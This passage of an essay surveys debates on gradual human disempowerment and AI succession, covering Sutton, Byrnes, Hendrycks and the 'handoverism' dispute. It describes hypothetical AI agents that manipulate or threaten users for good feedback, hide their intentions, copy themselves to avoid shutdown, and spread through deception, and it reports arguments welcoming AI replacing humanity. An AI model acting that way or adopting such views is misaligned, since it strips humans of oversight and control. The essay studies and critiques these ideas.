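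The shareholders still receive the profits, so power has not yet passed fully to AI. But their ownership depends on the state, which is under similar pressure. A government funded by income taxes needs its citizens to work and cooperate. If most of its revenue came from highly automated firms, and AI did most of its administration and policing, it could ignore a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens.

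Even if humans lost control, AI might not succeed them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. They point out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a market full of automated insurers, each reacting to the others, might reach an outcome that no person or machine had chosen.

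### What would settle the disagreement

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. They describe a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is not how people usually behave. In the insurer's case, customers with rejected claims would sue, employees would organize and politicians would take up the cause. A law requiring every insurer to keep its human reviewers would remove the advantage of dropping them, at least within one country.

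This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is certain. But protest works largely because firms and governments need the people who are protesting, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account that need shrinks. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while workers and voters still had something to withhold.

Both sides expect people to delegate more to AI, so a rise in delegation will not show which of them is right. A better test is whether people can take decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If some insurers brought back human review after a scandal, it would support Narayanan if they kept their customers and could still find competent reviewers, and Kulveit and colleagues if they went bankrupt or nobody was left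 who could judge a claim. One could also check whether governments that depend less on taxes from wages are less responsive to voters.

The evidence so far is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions and appeared to follow them word for word. The potential for disempowerment rose over time in data from user feedback, for unclear reasons. But the study concerns individuals, who can usually stop asking for such scripts.

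Clark's account of Anthropic is closer to the insurer's case, and it partly supports both sides. As Claude took over more of the work, employees moved to checking its results, much as Narayanan would predict. But Clark also says one of their largest tasks is working out how to "productively get out of the way", because humans often slow the systems down. He expects autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue to exist by November 2027. If they appear, courts and regulators will be able to find out how easily people can overrule them.

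## Should succession be welcomed?

Sutton encourages people to "think positively" about succession, though he grants that it could turn out badly. His reasons concern what AI is and how well humanity has done so far.

### Sutton's case

Sutton told Patel that working out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds and to think better. He also took "the point of view of the universe" and divided its history into four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Now people are designing minds that will be able to design other minds, and he thinks humanity should be proud of starting this stage.

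Sutton also says people can choose whether to count AIs as part of humanity. They can see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He admits it is odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice. He went further in an interview for David A. Price's October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Price had first come across such views in a post where Sutton asked why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it became smarter than them.

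The case for welcoming succession has considerable merit. Every generation hands the world to people it cannot control, and most parents hope their children will surpass them. If people matter because they think, learn and pursue goals, it is hard to see why it should make a difference whether a brain or a chip does these things.

The comparison between AIs and children is weaker when applied to an off button. Turning off a child would kill it, whereas engineers can save a copy of an AI, find out what went wrong and start it again. Calling an AI offspring may change how people feel about it but doesn't change what the AI will do.

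### The exchange with Patel

Patel accepted all four steps but took little comfort from the idea of kinship. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little say in who holds power, and that their feelings about change depend on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

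Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. He said a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what would come next before supporting a revolution. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first". He asked how much control one species on one planet should have. He would rather people worked on their own goals and families, because people who insist on different futures for the whole world will come into conflict.

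A low opinion of the present strengthens Patel's point. Suppose the world today is worth 3 out of 10, a good succession would be worth 9, and a bad one 0. If the two outcomes are equally likely, succession is worth 4.5 on average, 1.5 more than today. If careful preparation raised the chance of a good outcome to 80%, the average would rise by another 2.7, to 7.2. So even someone who thinks the world is in a bad state should care a lot about steering the change.

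Patel's last comparison was with raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can teach both to behave decently if they ever hold power. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said people can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, and could aim for the same with AI. Sutton accepted much of this and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He also expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents.

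Sutton and Patel ended up closer to agreement than they began. But Patel's comparison assumes that developers know how to give an AI good values, and they may not know how to do this for the kind of AI Sutton wants to build.

### Teaching a reinforcement learner to care

In the 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, a reinforcement learning pioneer who worked on AlphaGo, propose agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They also sketch a way for users to steer these agents. A neural network would act as the reward function, choosing measurements that fit the user's request and combining them into a score. If the user typed "improve my fitness", the score might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the score in response.

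Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning this type of AI, agrees that such agents are coming. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan would produce an AI like a human sociopath, which would cooperate only as long as that suited it.

Byrnes starts with the gap between a measurement and what the user wants. An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and a more powerful one could force the user to exercise forever. Rewarding the agent for the user's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because it could then threaten or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. The network can select from many scores, but Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

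Engineers handle such problems today by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if it misbehaves, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work, and to make a lot of money, for quite a while, but to fail once an agent can foresee that its makers might switch it off. The agent will then plan around them, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.

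Byrnes argues that an agent would not learn kindness just by living among kind people, because watching people teaches it facts without making it care. An agent that sees a man queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream but gains no wish to wait its turn. Most humans want to fit in and follow norms because the brain's reward function includes social drives, which nobody understands well enough to copy. Sutton's agents would lack these drives, and they would also not learn by imitating human text, which is how large language models pick up much of their behavior. If Byrnes is right, large language models, which Sutton calls a dead end, may be safer successors than the agents he wants to build.

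Even with a good reward function, an agent could end up with aims that its programmers never wrote. It chooses its plans using a learned estimate of what is valuable, and that estimate can differ from the reward. People override their brain's reward in this way, to their own benefit, when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts.

One reader suggested that developers may have to solve this kind of cheating anyway before they can build extremely capable AI, and that the solution would also help with alignment. Byrnes expected ordinary fixes to deal with the dishonesty of early-2025 language models, but he worries about later systems that depend far more on reinforcement learning. His prediction is hard to test because the failure would appear only when an AI was capable enough to hide it. Since he thinks a solution probably exists, his argument is a reason to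 find one before handing over power, but it doesn't show that every succession would be bad.

Sutton has said in a talk that AIs "don't even exist yet" and that people may be projecting their fears onto an unfamiliar "other". Byrnes points out that Sutton already reasons about what future AIs will be able to do, so he can reason about their motives too. Sutton also hopes for decentralized cooperation, but the benefits of cooperation don't guarantee it, because a much stronger party may gain more by taking than by trading. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

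Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible, or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. That leaves out trying to solve alignment first. Sutton denies wanting humanity to die out, and Byrnes does not accuse him of it.

### Competition and the cosmic view

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition could produce selfish AIs even if some developers build good ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that natural selection can act on anything, living or not, whose variants pass on their traits and spread at different rates. He expects companies to copy and adapt the AI agents that serve them best against their rivals, which may be ones that deceive people or are hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish because they spread at the expense of others, whether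 or not they feel anything.

A small advantage is enough for agents that cut corners to become the majority. If they start as 1% of all agents and their numbers grow 10% a year relative to the rest, they outnumber the others after fifty years, because they start out outnumbered 99 to 1 and 1.1^50 is about 117.

This kind of selection would continue even if design replaced replication, as Sutton expects, because companies copy successful designs. A better answer to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and customers could likewise insist on trustworthy AI. This would work only if customers could tell which agents are trustworthy and could afford to use them when a less scrupulous agent would earn more.

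Hendrycks also denies that evolution is a guide to what is good. Evolution produced parasites as well as parental love. The same objection applies to Sutton's four stages, since a later stage of the universe is not necessarily better than an earlier one.

Hendrycks adds that delay matters very little on a cosmic scale. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and a thousand years is less than one ten-millionth of that. Anyone who really takes the point of view of the universe should gladly wait a thousand years for slightly better odds. People alive today could lose a great deal by waiting, including cures for their diseases, but that is a reason to hurry for the sake of humans rather than the universe.

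### Valuable to whom?

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes attending a symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. The organizer, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from one major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on.

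Samuel objects that nobody can rank species from the universe's point of view. Value is "always value to someone", she writes, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to Sutton's appeal to the universe, because the universe doesn't value stars over dust. The reply is weaker if AIs are conscious, because things could then be valuable to them too. But Faggella's argument depends on AIs being conscious, since replacing people with AIs that feel nothing would destroy what he wants to preserve.

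Samuel concedes that the usual humanist answer, to keep people as they are, isn't enough, because humans have always changed. Even farming reshaped their jaws. So humanists have to say which kinds of augmentation they would accept.

Émile P. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's futurists, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the debate has become too narrow, because the term "AI successionism" covers only people who want separate AI systems to displace humanity. Many others reject that idea but hope to become "posthuman" themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Some of them hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres thinks posthumans would soon replace ordinary humans, because they would have no use for people who were using up valuable resources.

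Sutton's prediction includes both AIs and augmented humans, so Torres's warning applies to it directly. Augmentation could be just as bad as succession by AI for anyone who stays unaugmented, even though it may sound gentler. But ordinary humans wouldn't necessarily be doomed if they became useless. Byrnes notes that working adults could kill their pets and retired parents and take their belongings, but they like having them around. The fate of ordinary humans would depend on whether their successors cared about them.

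### Would succession be voluntary?

Sutton's hope that change would be voluntary came into question in October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball urged his audience to reject it.

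*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a major AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity and hoped it would be benevolent. He told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option. Teslo discusses "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI, and asks where most people's consent would come in. According to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before her essay, so the figure is best read as an impression.

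In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI but stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have agency over the future.

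Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks could save lives. He would slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without "doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his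 earlier remarks.

Outside observers disagree about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls Axios's framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Williams doesn't believe the denial, and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in charge of a superintelligence. He considers every alternative to handover worse than handover itself, except not building a superintelligence.

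Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject handing society over to AI. But for succession to be voluntary, people must also be able to refuse it. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for AI companies' project of replacing people with machines. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that even some of the people doing this work want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

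Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough for a self-driving car, but it gets harder to maintain as people delegate more, which is how gradual disempowerment would happen. Every passenger might freely choose a self-driving car, and every company an AI manager, without anyone choosing a society that AI runs. Sutton's wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his prediction, because if succession is inevitable, people can welcome or regret it but cannot refuse it.
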